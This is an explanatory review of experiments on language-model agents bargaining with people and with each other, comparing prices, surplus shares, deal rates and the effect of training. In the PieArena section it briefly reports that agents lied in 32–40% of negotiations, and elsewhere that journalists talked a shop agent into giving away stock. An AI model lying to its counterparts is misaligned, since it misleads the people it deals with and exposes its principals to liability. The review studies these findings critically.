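| Offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| People's average earnings as first player | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| People's average earnings as second player | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
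| Games that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

Between 85% and 91% of games ended with the first offer, whoever the opponent was, which largely matched the prediction of immediate agreement. Patient agents in the supply-chain study seldom accepted a first offer, but the Osaka players knew everything about the game, had only one number to agree on, and lost far more by waiting.

The predicted split matched people's offers poorly. People almost never offered as little as 16 points, even to a machine that had no use for them. But they offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points less than they offered each other, and they proposed an even split to it a third as often.

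People refused low offers from GPT-5.4 about as often as low offers from another person. They refused less often when the agent's points might go to someone else, turning down 3 low offers out of 126 instead of 18 out of 129. Selfishness can't explain the drop, because a subject's own play now determined their pay only half the time, so refusing cost them less. Each condition had only 26 people, so a few stubborn individuals could have had a large effect on the result. The difference is still statistically significant, though less strongly, when the analysis accounts for repeated answers from the same person.

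People who went first earned about 5 points more against GPT-5.4 than against another person. Nearly all of this difference comes from failed deals: human pairs failed to agree in 11 of 130 games, while GPT-5.4 always reached a deal when the person went first. Excluding those failures, people who went first averaged about 56 points against either opponent. They took a larger share from GPT-5.4, but the total was smaller because some of those deals came late. Fu and colleagues instead interpret the 5-point difference as a stronger first-mover advantage against a machine.

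### How GPT-5.4 played

The agent's prompt gave the rules and told it to earn as many points as possible. It said nothing about fairness or tactics.

As first player, GPT-5.4 offered 40 points in 253 of 260 games. A second player could get no more than that by refusing, since even all 100 points would be worth only 40 one stage later. People still refused about one time in seven when the agent's points were worthless. They earned 36.7 points on average, compared with the 40 they would have earned by accepting every offer.

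In a follow-up, Fu and colleagues had the model make 260 more opening offers and explain them. It offered 40 in 75% of cases and the theory's 16 in 10%. The explanations were mostly about discounting and rarely mentioned fairness, and their reasoning was sometimes wrong. In one, the model wrote that the second player's best hope after refusing was to get all 100 points in the third stage, which would be worth 16. This overlooks the second stage, where the second player makes the offer. The correct calculation also gives 16, but the model offered 40 "to make acceptance attractive".

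As second player, GPT-5.4 made the same mistake as many human subjects. It refused 41 of 260 opening offers, and in 40 of those cases its counteroffer would have earned it less than the offer it refused. It usually proposed to keep 40 points, which is optimal in the second stage according to the theory. But after discounting, those points are worth only 16 at the time of the first offer, so it should have accepted any offer above 16. In the follow-up, it accepted an offer of 24 only 30% of the time and an offer of 30 only 62% of the time.

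The agent lost points through these refusals, but they also made low offers less profitable than higher ones. A first player who expects the acceptance rates from the follow-up, and a counteroffer of 60 (worth 36 points) after a refusal, would expect an opening offer of 30 to earn 0.62 × 70 + 0.38 × 36, or about 57 points. An offer of 38, which GPT-5.4 accepted 98% of the time, would earn about 61.5. The theory's offer of 16 would earn little more than 36, because the agent would nearly always refuse it. People offered 38.2 on average, so their smaller offers to GPT-5.4 may reflect good judgment as much as a weaker concern for fairness.

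GPT-5.4 therefore settled between the equilibrium and an even split, as people usually do. The experiment can't show how much of this was a response to patience, because it used only one pair of discount factors and always gave the first move to the more patient side. Swapping the discount factors would raise the predicted opening offer from 16 to 36. If an agent still offered 40 after the swap, the discount factors would be having little effect on its offer.

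### Equal totals from different trades

Researchers can also compare people with models by giving both the same game without having them play each other. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, with 216 people in the United States, two models from 2024 and a purpose-built program.

Three players each start with ten chips of each color, with two to four colors in play. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other color, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. The players take turns proposing a trade, such as four red chips for three green ones, and either of the other two may accept. After nine turns, each human player receives the increase in the value of their chips as a bonus.

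The program is a *Bayesian agent*, which means it assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, which is the gain if someone accepts multiplied by the chance that someone will. Whenever a player accepts or refuses a trade, the program rules out the values that don't fit that decision. It accepts any trade that leaves it better off.

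Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total gain possible without making anyone worse off, and scored each group by how much of it the players achieved.

| Players | Two colors | Three colors | Four colors | Proposer's average gain in accepted trades, three colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 |
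| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 |

GPT-4o and people earned similar totals, but GPT-4o kept much less for itself in the trades it proposed. In the three-color game, it gave up an average of 1.8 chips for each chip it received when its proposals were accepted, while people traded close to one for one. Other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted its generous trades. The Bayesian agents asked for much more and were often refused, but their groups earned the most.

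The totals can't reveal this difference because a price only moves money between players. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, selling it creates 70 cents of gain at any price in between. Now suppose two players make two such trades, each proposing one:

- Two generous players each keep 10 cents from the trade they propose and get 60 cents from the other, which makes 70 cents each.
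- Two tough players each keep 60 cents from their own proposal and get 10 cents from the other, which also makes 70 cents each.
- When a generous player meets a tough one, the generous player gets 20 cents and the tough player gets 120.

The total is 140 cents every time. Only the mixed pair shows what generosity costs, and every group in this experiment contained only one kind of negotiator. The results therefore don't show how much GPT-4o would have lost to people, or whether people would have accepted the Bayesian agents' demands.

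Generous trades can also use up chips that a player needs later. GPT-4o often accepted or proposed an early trade and then lacked the chips for a better one. Haste does more direct harm in this way than by leading to a low price, because the whole group can lose.

People's one-for-one trades may reflect fairness norms, as Qian and colleagues suggest, or people may trade this way because the rule is easy to follow. Chips of different colors have different values, so swapping equal numbers needn't divide the gain equally. People's midpoint offers in the house sale are better evidence of an even split, because both sides were haggling over money.

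Gemini 1.5 Pro made a more basic error. In the two-color game, it lost an average of 31 cents on its accepted proposals, although its prompt included an instruction to propose only trades that left it better off.

### What "MBA-level" means

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had people negotiate with a model in *PieArena*, a benchmark that uses cases from business-school courses. The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds. A program then converts the final terms into points and calculates how the two sides divided the surplus, or "pie". The data cover 167 sessions with students finishing an MBA negotiation course at an elite American university, and more than 25,000 negotiations between agents.

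The description "MBA-level" rests on three comparisons with those students, and only two of them involve students facing a model.

In the first case, the sale of a property, the two sides negotiate only the price. The students always sold and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, always bought. In the 68 completed deals analyzed, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average. About 8% of sessions ended without a deal, but GPT-5 would still be well ahead if those counted as zero for both sides.

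The students only played sellers, so GPT-5 may have taken 60% as the buyer because the case favored buyers. Having some students bargain with each other would have tested this. If student buyers also took 60% from student sellers, GPT-5 would be no better at buying than a student.

The second case is a job offer with seven issues, such as salary, starting date and location, where both sides gain by trading concessions. The students played either role. Over 40 deals, they took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%. The difference was not significant, but 40 deals are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side. The students had also just been coached in this kind of negotiation, so the two cases differ in more than the number of issues.

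In the third comparison, 23 pairs of students negotiated another job offer, and pairs of identical models did the same. The score is the surplus both sides created together, as a fraction of the maximum. Like the totals in the chip game, it doesn't show how well a model would do against a student.

Zhu and colleagues tested the models in two forms. The *bare* model receives the case and the conversation so far, then writes its reply. The other form adds *scaffolding*, software that makes the model take extra steps before it replies. In one, the model records what each side seems to want and believe. In another, it sets a goal and chooses tactics for the round.

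| Negotiators | Surplus created, bare model | Surplus created, with scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | 87.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without scaffolding, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse. With scaffolding, no model was significantly worse than the students. Scaffolding helped the weaker models most, presumably because the stronger ones were already working out what the other side wanted.

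The selection process favors the models in this comparison. To enter the final pool, a model generally had to complete this same case with a valid deal, while the students did not have to pass any such test. Only 13 of the 326 models initially listed made the final pool.

Scaffolding mattered less when GPT-5 haggled with students over the property. GPT-5 took significantly more than the students with or without scaffolding, and the two versions' results did not differ significantly. In the seven-issue case, the students faced only the scaffolded version, so it is unknown how GPT-5 would have done without scaffolding.

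"MBA-level" therefore means that one model matched or beat students from one course in two cases. Experienced negotiators may be harder to beat. In negotiations between agents, Zhu and colleagues recorded lie rates of 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Those rates make it hard to accept their broader claim that leading agents are "already intellectually and psychologically capable of deployment in high-stakes economic settings". A principal may be liable for what its agent tells a customer, even if a lie wins a better price.

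### Human retailers and model suppliers

In Chen and Huang's *Haggling with a Bot* (2026), human retailers bargain with model suppliers over the wholesale price and quantity in a supply contract. According to Fu and colleagues, the results mostly resembled earlier results from bargaining between people.

The exception came when the retailer both bore the *inventory risk*, meaning it paid for any units it couldn't sell, and could exchange only structured offers with the supplier. The model suppliers then won higher wholesale prices and shifted surplus to themselves. One possible reason is that a retailer facing this risk has a good argument for a lower price but can't make it with numbers alone. A model supplier that responds to sympathetic arguments, as GPT-4 did to begging, would also bargain harder when the retailer can't make them.

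*When LLM Agents Negotiate* adds that the model suppliers needed guidance about the lowest profit to accept before they behaved stably. The human retailers were therefore bargaining with a model whose designers had chosen its profit floor. That floor may have affected how hard a supplier held out as much as the model itself did.

A tougher agent can also damage the relationship with the other side. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) had human suppliers negotiate with a buyer built on ChatGPT. When prompted to be competitive, the buyer won larger discounts and closed deals sooner, but the suppliers trusted it less and were less satisfied. This probably matters more to a firm that will need the same supplier next year than to one that buys only once.

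### People adapt to a machine

People who bargain with a model usually know that it is a model, and that knowledge changes what the experiment measures. Liang and Xu avoided human opponents in the supply-chain study so that they could observe the agents without people's reactions to them. Their measurements are cleaner as a result, but we can't use them to predict what would happen with a human buyer or seller.

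When GPT-5.4 replaced a human opponent in Osaka, three things changed at once: the subjects knew they were facing a machine, the machine played differently from a person, and nobody received its winnings. The condition in which another person might receive those winnings helps to isolate the third change. To separate the other two, an experimenter could tell all subjects that their opponent might be a person or a model. Any remaining difference between games against people and games against models would come from how the opponent played. Comparing these games with ones in which subjects knew which they faced would show the effect of knowing.

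Other experiments suggest that knowing the opponent is an AI matters, but their results differ on how. Fu and colleagues describe a study by Erlei and colleagues (2022) in which many people preferred a human opponent even when choosing one cost them money. In a repeated ultimatum game run by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), people rejected unfavorable offers from AI more often than similar offers from people. The Osaka subjects showed no such difference overall, and in the last five rounds they were more forgiving of GPT-5.4 than of each other. They also reported less anger and disappointment against the agent. People may feel no need to punish a low offer if they see it as a machine's output.

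People may also try tactics on a machine that they would not try on a person, as the journalists did when they talked the newsroom's shop agent into giving away its stock. In Osaka, people who faced GPT-5.4 were somewhat more likely to say they had probed for the lowest offer it would accept, but the evidence for this difference is weak.

People's opening offers also fell with experience, by about 0.9 points a round across all three conditions, and by the later rounds they accepted nearly every low offer from GPT-5.4. The agent kept no memory from one round to the next, so only the people could learn from earlier games. A firm that uses the same agent with the same suppliers every month would give those suppliers a similar advantage unless the agent could draw on records of past deals. PieArena's cases are single negotiations, so GPT-5 got its 60% share before its opponents had a chance to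 learn its habits.

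## Do stronger or specially trained models hold out longer, and does it pay?

A firm that wants an agent to bargain for it can pay for a stronger model or train a cheaper one. Either is worth the money only if the agent gets better terms without losing too many deals.

The best evidence on the choice of model comes from the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, which used five models from 2025. Each pairing of buyer and seller negotiated over 400 items on which a deal could benefit both sides and 200 on which it could not. The seller named the first price, the two sides then took turns, and the talks ended after at most ten turns. There was no penalty for waiting before that limit.

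### High openings and long talks

The table shows how the models did as sellers when a deal was possible. The concession rate is the fraction of the remaining distance to its limit that a seller gave up with each new offer. The last column multiplies the two before it, so it counts a failed negotiation as zero.

| Seller | Opening price as a multiple of its limit | Concession rate | Turns | Share of surplus in deals | Deals reached | Share over all attempts |
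|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 55% | 6.9 | 77.0% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 43% | 7.1 | 72.6% | 91.7% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 52% | 6.1 | 57.7% | 95.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 54% | 6.0 | 57.6% | 94.9% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 50% | 6.0 | 49.6% | 92.1% | 45.7% |

o3 conceded at the fastest rate of the five and still took the largest share, because it started so high. Suppose each model sold the bicycle, with a limit of 200 dollars, and behaved exactly as its averages imply. Their first three offers would be:

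- o3: 608, 384 and 283 dollars;
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 412, 321 and 269 dollars;
- GPT-4.1: 414, 303 and 249 dollars.

A buyer who can pay at most $300 could accept only the third offer from each model, and o3's third offer would earn the seller $34 more than GPT-4.1's.

These openings are less extreme than they sound, because the simulation set sellers' limits far below the listed prices. For items from Craigslist, it set the lowest past price at half the listed price, then drew the seller's limit from between 60% and 90% of that lowest price. A seller who repeated the listed price would therefore open at about 2.7 times its limit on average. Only o3 clearly opened higher.

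Gemini 2.5 Pro made smaller concessions and lost more deals than any other seller, but it still collected more of the available surplus than GPT-4.1, which collected 54.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 72.6% of the surplus in the deals it closed, so it needed to close just over 76% of its negotiations to beat GPT-4.1, and it closed 91.7%.

o3's longer negotiations would probably still benefit its principal if delay reduced a deal's value. As a seller, o3 negotiated for about 0.8 turns longer than GPT-4.1 on average. If both models kept bargaining as they did, o3's principal would still gain more than GPT-4.1's unless each turn of delay cut the deal's value by more than about 31% (a discount factor below about 0.69). This threshold is rough because the average number of turns includes failed negotiations, but few principals lose that much value while waiting for one more message.

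The same two models led as buyers, with o3 taking 47.2% of the surplus in its deals and Gemini 2.5 Pro taking 44.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, with 24.3%. It gave up 67% of its remaining room with each new offer, yet closed only 86.4% of possible deals, the lowest rate of any model in either role. Bergemann and colleagues treat this as a result of being accommodating. But they calculated concession rates only from completed deals, and link the low deal rate to more walk-aways. Flash seems to have conceded quickly in some negotiations and left others too soon.

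o3's firmness as a buyer also pushed sellers into mistakes. On items where no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own limit 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. o3 never made that mistake as a seller.

Bergemann's team interprets o3's success as *price discrimination*, which means charging each buyer as much as that buyer will pay. As a seller, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% from another copy of o3. That difference could just reflect how hard each buyer resisted. A seller that had worked out what its buyers could pay would also take a similar share of the surplus from buyers with high and low spending limits. But Flash kept 6% against o3 when its limit was in the lowest fifth and 17.5% when it was in the highest.

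All five models had the same prompt, which recommended aggressive openings and gradual concessions. The tournament therefore shows how far each model took this advice, and is weaker evidence of how it would bargain without it. Even so, the results are evidence against Shah and colleagues' view, based on four small models, that better models do not bargain better. They also fit the supply-chain study, where GPT-5.2 held out for more than a smaller model from the same family did.

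Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 2026) described a Yale study of five leading models without naming them or the winner. Bergemann works at Yale, and his tournament had the same number of models and negotiations, so this is almost certainly the same study. The winner of his tournament was o3, which was more than a year and a half old when the article appeared.

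### Teaching small models to hold out

Yao Fu and colleagues made an early attempt to improve a language model's bargaining in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (2023). Agents bargained with each other, a critic helped pick out strong transcripts, and the agents then read these as examples. This method got better prices without changing the model itself. Bergemann and colleagues cite 2022 work by Green and Plunkett, who trained neural networks on eBay records. Those agents, which were not language models, outperformed people by opening more aggressively and bargaining longer.

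Bergemann's own training experiment used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, and had two stages.

In the first stage, DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, bargained with copies of itself, and the Qwen models learned to imitate it by reproducing its next turn from the conversation so far.

The second stage was reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The model tried each negotiation eight times, and each attempt earned a reward:

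**R = 0.5 × format + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + share**

Format measures whether the model wrote its commands properly, and execution measures whether they ran. Consistency falls if the model accepts a worse deal than one it refused earlier, or proposes terms that are worse for the other side than ones that side has already rejected. Share is the model's part of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal. Training then made the model more likely to repeat its choices from attempts that scored above the average of the eight, and less likely to repeat its choices from the others.

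The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 on items where a deal was possible. Each cell is the share of surplus in completed deals multiplied by the deal rate.

| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 22.4% × 70.0% = 15.7% | 40.8% × 86.3% = 35.2% | 20.4% × 69.8% = 14.2% |
| 8B seller | 32.5% × 80.0% = 26.0% | 60.6% × 70.3% = 42.5% | 31.7% × 78.3% = 24.8% |
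| 14B buyer | 23.3% × 97.3% = 22.7% | 44.8% × 71.8% = 32.1% | 22.0% × 95.5% = 21.0% |
| 14B seller | 39.4% × 97.3% = 38.3% | 58.0% × 49.3% = 28.6% | 40.2% × 99.0% = 39.8% |

Imitation raised the share in every case, and in three of the four the gain outweighed any lost deals. The exception was the larger model as a seller. Its share grew by about half, so it needed to close at least 66% of its deals to avoid losing out overall, but it closed only 49%. On the bicycle's surplus of 100 dollars, the seller's principal would earn about 29 dollars per attempt, down from 38, and the buyers it turned away would lose too. As a buyer, the same model nearly doubled its share and closed 72% of its deals, well above the 51% it needed to break even. The pattern was the same against o3-mini, which the models had not met in training.

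Imitation also helped most where the untrained models were weakest. When the 8B buyer's limit was in the lowest fifth, it took 1.8% of the surplus against o3-mini before training and 31.5% after imitation. When no good deal existed, imitation cut the rate at which the 8B seller sold below its limit to GPT-4.1 from 4% to 0.5%, but reinforcement learning brought it back to 4%.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the second stage's results to the reward. Walking away always earns a share of zero, even when it is the right choice, so they argue that the model learns to close deals. This explanation fits the 14B seller but not the other three cases. When a deal was possible, reinforcement learning lowered the average of the reward's share term (the final number in each cell) for both buyers and the 8B seller, even against the opponent they were trained on. The 8B buyer also closed fewer deals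 after this training, which would not happen if it had learned to close them.

Something else must have gone wrong. The other parts of the reward may have outweighed the share, since they can add up to 1.5 points, more than the share can. The training also ended negotiations that grew too long for the model's context and gave them a reward of zero. This affected only about 3% of negotiations at first, but it acted as a small penalty for holding out. Neither problem explains why most results returned almost exactly to where they had started, especially when the training penalized the model for moving away from what it had learned by imitation.

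Reinforcement learning made the Qwen3-30B buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* open with a lower offer, so it doesn't necessarily make a model less firm. Bergemann's study doesn't report opening offers or concession rates for its trained models, so it is unclear whether imitation taught them to start higher, concede more slowly or both.

### Longer talks about more than price

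When a contract has several terms, longer talks can increase the deal's total value as well as settle how it is split, because each side has time to learn which terms matter most to the other.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested this with AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Agents negotiate a price along with terms such as delivery time or the length of a lease. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, and others have several of each. Every model bargained with copies of itself for up to 20 rounds. For a valid deal in round t, each side scores

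**0.99^(t − 1) × (20 + 80 × share)**

where share is its gain as a fraction of the largest surplus possible. A failed negotiation earns a small penalty.

| Model | Average rounds | Negotiations that ran out of time | Buyer's score | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 0.6% | 45.6 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.5 | 3.1% | 34.9 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6 | 7.5% | 30.7 | 34.6 |
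| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.2 | 5.7% | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| InternVL3-38B | 3.2 | 8.2% | 21.8 | 23.3 |

The two smaller models settled fastest and did worst. If the averages count a failed negotiation as 20 rounds, InternVL3-38B's successful ones took less than two rounds, hardly enough to learn what the other side wanted. Gemini's extra 2.5 rounds lowered its score by only about 2.5%. When failures count as zero, the two sides in Gemini's negotiations together gained 54% of the largest possible surplus, compared with 29% for InternVL3-38B.

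But the length of a negotiation alone doesn't explain the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 negotiated for two more rounds than GPT-5.4, and the two created almost the same value. Thinking about the other side seems to help more directly. When Qwen3-VL-32B stopped writing down an estimate of the other side's limit and tactics before each reply, its combined score for value and fairness fell from 30.9 to 27.4 in the tasks without competing buyers or sellers.

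Neither buyers nor sellers did better across all models. Gemini's buyers gained more than its sellers by about 10% of the largest possible surplus, and Qwen's sellers gained more than its buyers by about the same amount. The buyer spoke first in each round here. In Bergemann's tournament, the seller named the first price and usually took more than half of the surplus, so part of the sellers' advantage there may have come from the opening price. The opening price can't explain all of it, because Claude's and Qwen's sellers did better than their buyers here even though the buyers spoke first.

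### When both sides ask for too much

Many of the models in earlier experiments settled for too little, but strong models can also hold out for too much. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave ten models from 2025 and 2026 different amounts of information about the other side and measured how much of the possible gain the models achieved.

The losses were largest in a *double auction*, where three buyers each submit one bid and three sellers each submit one asking price, all at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of the two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Nobody can revise a price or talk.

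In one condition, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew every value and cost exactly. The extra information reduced Claude Opus 5.5's gains from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum, Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.1's from 98.9% to 91.0%. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash's gains did not fall.

For example, a buyer might value an item at 80 dollars when the seller's cost is 30. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 70 and the seller ask for 40, and they trade at 55. Once both know the figures, the buyer bids 40 because that covers the seller's cost, and the seller asks for 70 because the item is worth more than that to the buyer. They don't trade, and they lose a surplus of 50 dollars. In the experiment, the auction still paired the right buyers and sellers, and those pairs would have achieved more than 99% of the possible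 gains if they had traded.

These auctions had only one round, so no agent could hold out. The results differed in two-party bargaining over a single item, where the agents exchanged up to six messages. Full information raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100% with six messages, and GPT-5.1's from 70% to 93.3% with four. But the deals became less equal. Erdogan and colleagues score an equal split as 1, a 75–25 split as 0.75 and a 90–10 split as 0.36. Among completed deals, Grok 4.7's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17 and GPT-5.1's from 0.84 to 0.24.

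That is close to what theory predicts, though it looks like overreach. Waiting carried no penalty, both sides knew both limits, and the last message could only accept or refuse. The side that opened could therefore also make the last offer, and in theory it should get the whole surplus. With six messages, Grok 4.7's sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they opened and 17.4% when the buyer did. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the theory less closely. With six messages and full information, it scored 0.92 among completed deals, which is close to an even split. This made it one of the most even-handed models when it had time to talk, although in the auctions it had lost many trades by setting its prices too aggressively.

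Pressing harder can also benefit one side while reducing the total gain. In a third game, two agents traded units of two goods, and one side, B, could sometimes gain more by demanding a lopsided exchange. When GPT-6 Sol's agents learned each other's exact values in those games, B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total and the other side's fell by 22.5%. But the same information helped other models find better trades. Claude Sonnet 5's total across all the trading games, for example, rose from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum.

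Some of the agents' hard bargaining came from following the trading prompt, which instructed them to maximize their own gain and not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable. The main tests also ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have prevented some of the failed auctions.

### A calculation about delay or a habit of high demands?

The evidence favors high demands. Bergemann's tournament and Erdogan's games didn't penalize delay, so the only risk in going another round was running out of turns. AgenticPay does reduce the value of late deals, but the prompts that Liu and colleagues print don't tell the agents this. So the differences between models in these experiments can't come from different calculations about the penalty for delay.

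o3's negotiations seem to run long because it opens high. A seller that starts at three times its limit needs several concessions before a buyer can accept, even if each concession is large. In the auctions, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 made excessive demands even though there was no later round to wait for.

The 14B seller trained by imitation is the clearest example of a model bargaining out of habit. Before training, it took a smaller share from o3-mini than from GPT-4.1. After training, it took about 60% from both, but even more of its negotiations with o3-mini ended without a deal. It had learned to ask for a lot, but not to lower its demands when the other side held firm.

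GPT-5.1 offers the best evidence of calculation. In the six-message games with full information, it often waited until the last possible offer to raise its demand. Against other models, it did so in 53 of the 70 games in which it made such an offer, compared with 19 of 49 when it knew only that a profitable deal existed. A negotiator with a fixed habit would be more likely to open high and come down. GPT-5.1 seems to have recognized that the other side could no longer make a counteroffer, although full information also changed which games lasted that long. Making the last offer matters even when there is no penalty for delay.

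Models in the supply-chain study did respond to the cost of delay when told about it, though too weakly. A direct test would have o3 sell the same items with and without a stated cost to the seller for each turn. If o3 takes that cost into account, it would open lower or settle sooner when the cost applies, but if it relies on habit, it would still open at three times its limit.

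## What happens when agents bargain over real goods for real people?

The goods in Bergemann's tournament came from a dataset, and nobody owned them or wanted to buy them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company had copies of Claude buy and sell its employees' belongings for a week in December 2025, without asking the owners to approve any deal.

The 69 volunteers worked in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The company put the answers into the agent's prompt and gave each person a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, taking turns in random order.

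Anthropic ran four such markets at once, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants learned which one after answering a survey. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

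### What the stronger model was worth

Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

These differences are better compared with the mean price of $20.05 than with the median of $12, because a few expensive items raise the average gain as well as the average price. Using the median makes the differences look larger. Having the stronger model gained sellers about 13% of the mean price and saved buyers about 12%. The average participant in the real market sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. Someone represented by Haiku in that many sales and purchases would have ended up about $14 worse off than with the stronger model.

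Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is less reliable than the $2.45 difference for the same item. It is more than twice as large, so much of it probably comes from differences in what the two groups bought.

Better haggling may not be the whole explanation either. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35. Opus had asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up. Haiku had asked for $40 and came down. The asking prices already differed by $20, two thirds of the final $30 difference, and Opus never had to hold out against a low offer.

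### Sixty-five dollars for a folding bike

One sale shows the haggling step by step. Both agents ran on Opus, and one represented an employee named Rowan, who had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

1. Rowan's agent advertised for a bike of any kind and announced that it had up to $100 to spend.
2. The seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75, "but open to talking it through".
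3. Rowan's agent pleaded poverty, pointed out that the tires and latch needed work, and offered $55.
4. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, and Rowan's agent accepted.

The price is exactly halfway between the two offers, and the agents reached it only two moves after the seller named a price. People on eBay often settle in the same way. But this price may not split the surplus evenly. If the bike was worth $100 to Rowan and the seller would have taken $40, an even split would have been $70.

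Both agents could have bargained harder. The buyer revealed its budget before anyone asked, which made its later claim to be short of money hard to believe. The seller knew about the $100 budget but asked for only $75, then dropped its price by $10 at the first objection. It could have tried $70 first, since sending another message carried no penalty. If the buyer had offered $35 instead of $55, a seller that split the difference would have proposed $55.

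In another market, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The $27 difference is about ten times an Opus seller's average advantage, so the bike is an extreme example.

### A loss that people did not notice

The survey found little evidence that people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, felt worse off. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant.

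Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, the preference for Opus could easily be chance, but the survey can't rule out that some people sensed a difference.

Most people would probably not notice that a weaker agent had gotten them a worse deal. A seller who receives $38 for a broken bike thinks the price is fair, and would learn that a better agent could get $65 only if someone reran the sale with that agent, which doesn't happen in an ordinary market.

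### Did it help to ask for a tough agent?

Some participants wanted Claude to bargain hard, including one who told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. But one man was selling to coworkers and did not want them to think of him as a haggler. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which people had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

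Aggressive sellers were not detectably more likely to sell an item. They received about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others.

Adjusting for the asking price may remove part of the effect that Anthropic wanted to measure. Opening high is one of the main ways to bargain hard, and it is how o3 succeeded as a seller in Bergemann's tournament. But someone selling a snowboard will ask for more than someone selling a mug, whatever their temperament. Because participants chose their own instructions, the data can't show whether higher asking prices came from harder bargaining or more valuable goods. Comparisons between models are more reliable because Anthropic assigned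 the models at random in the mixed markets.

### Swapping books

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), deliberately varied the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. After a short chat about what they liked to read, each sent a Claude agent to pitch, haggle and make deals with the other agents. The goal was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

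To check how well the agents knew the people they represented, Anthropic had each participant rank ten books and compared that ranking with the agent's. The two rankings put 61% of the 45 possible pairs of books in the same order, while guessing would get half. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. The agent was still wrong about the other 39%, so it may bargain skillfully for a book that its participant wants less than another.

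Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, and that the agents traded well on the information they had. The same problem had appeared earlier in Project Deal, where one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

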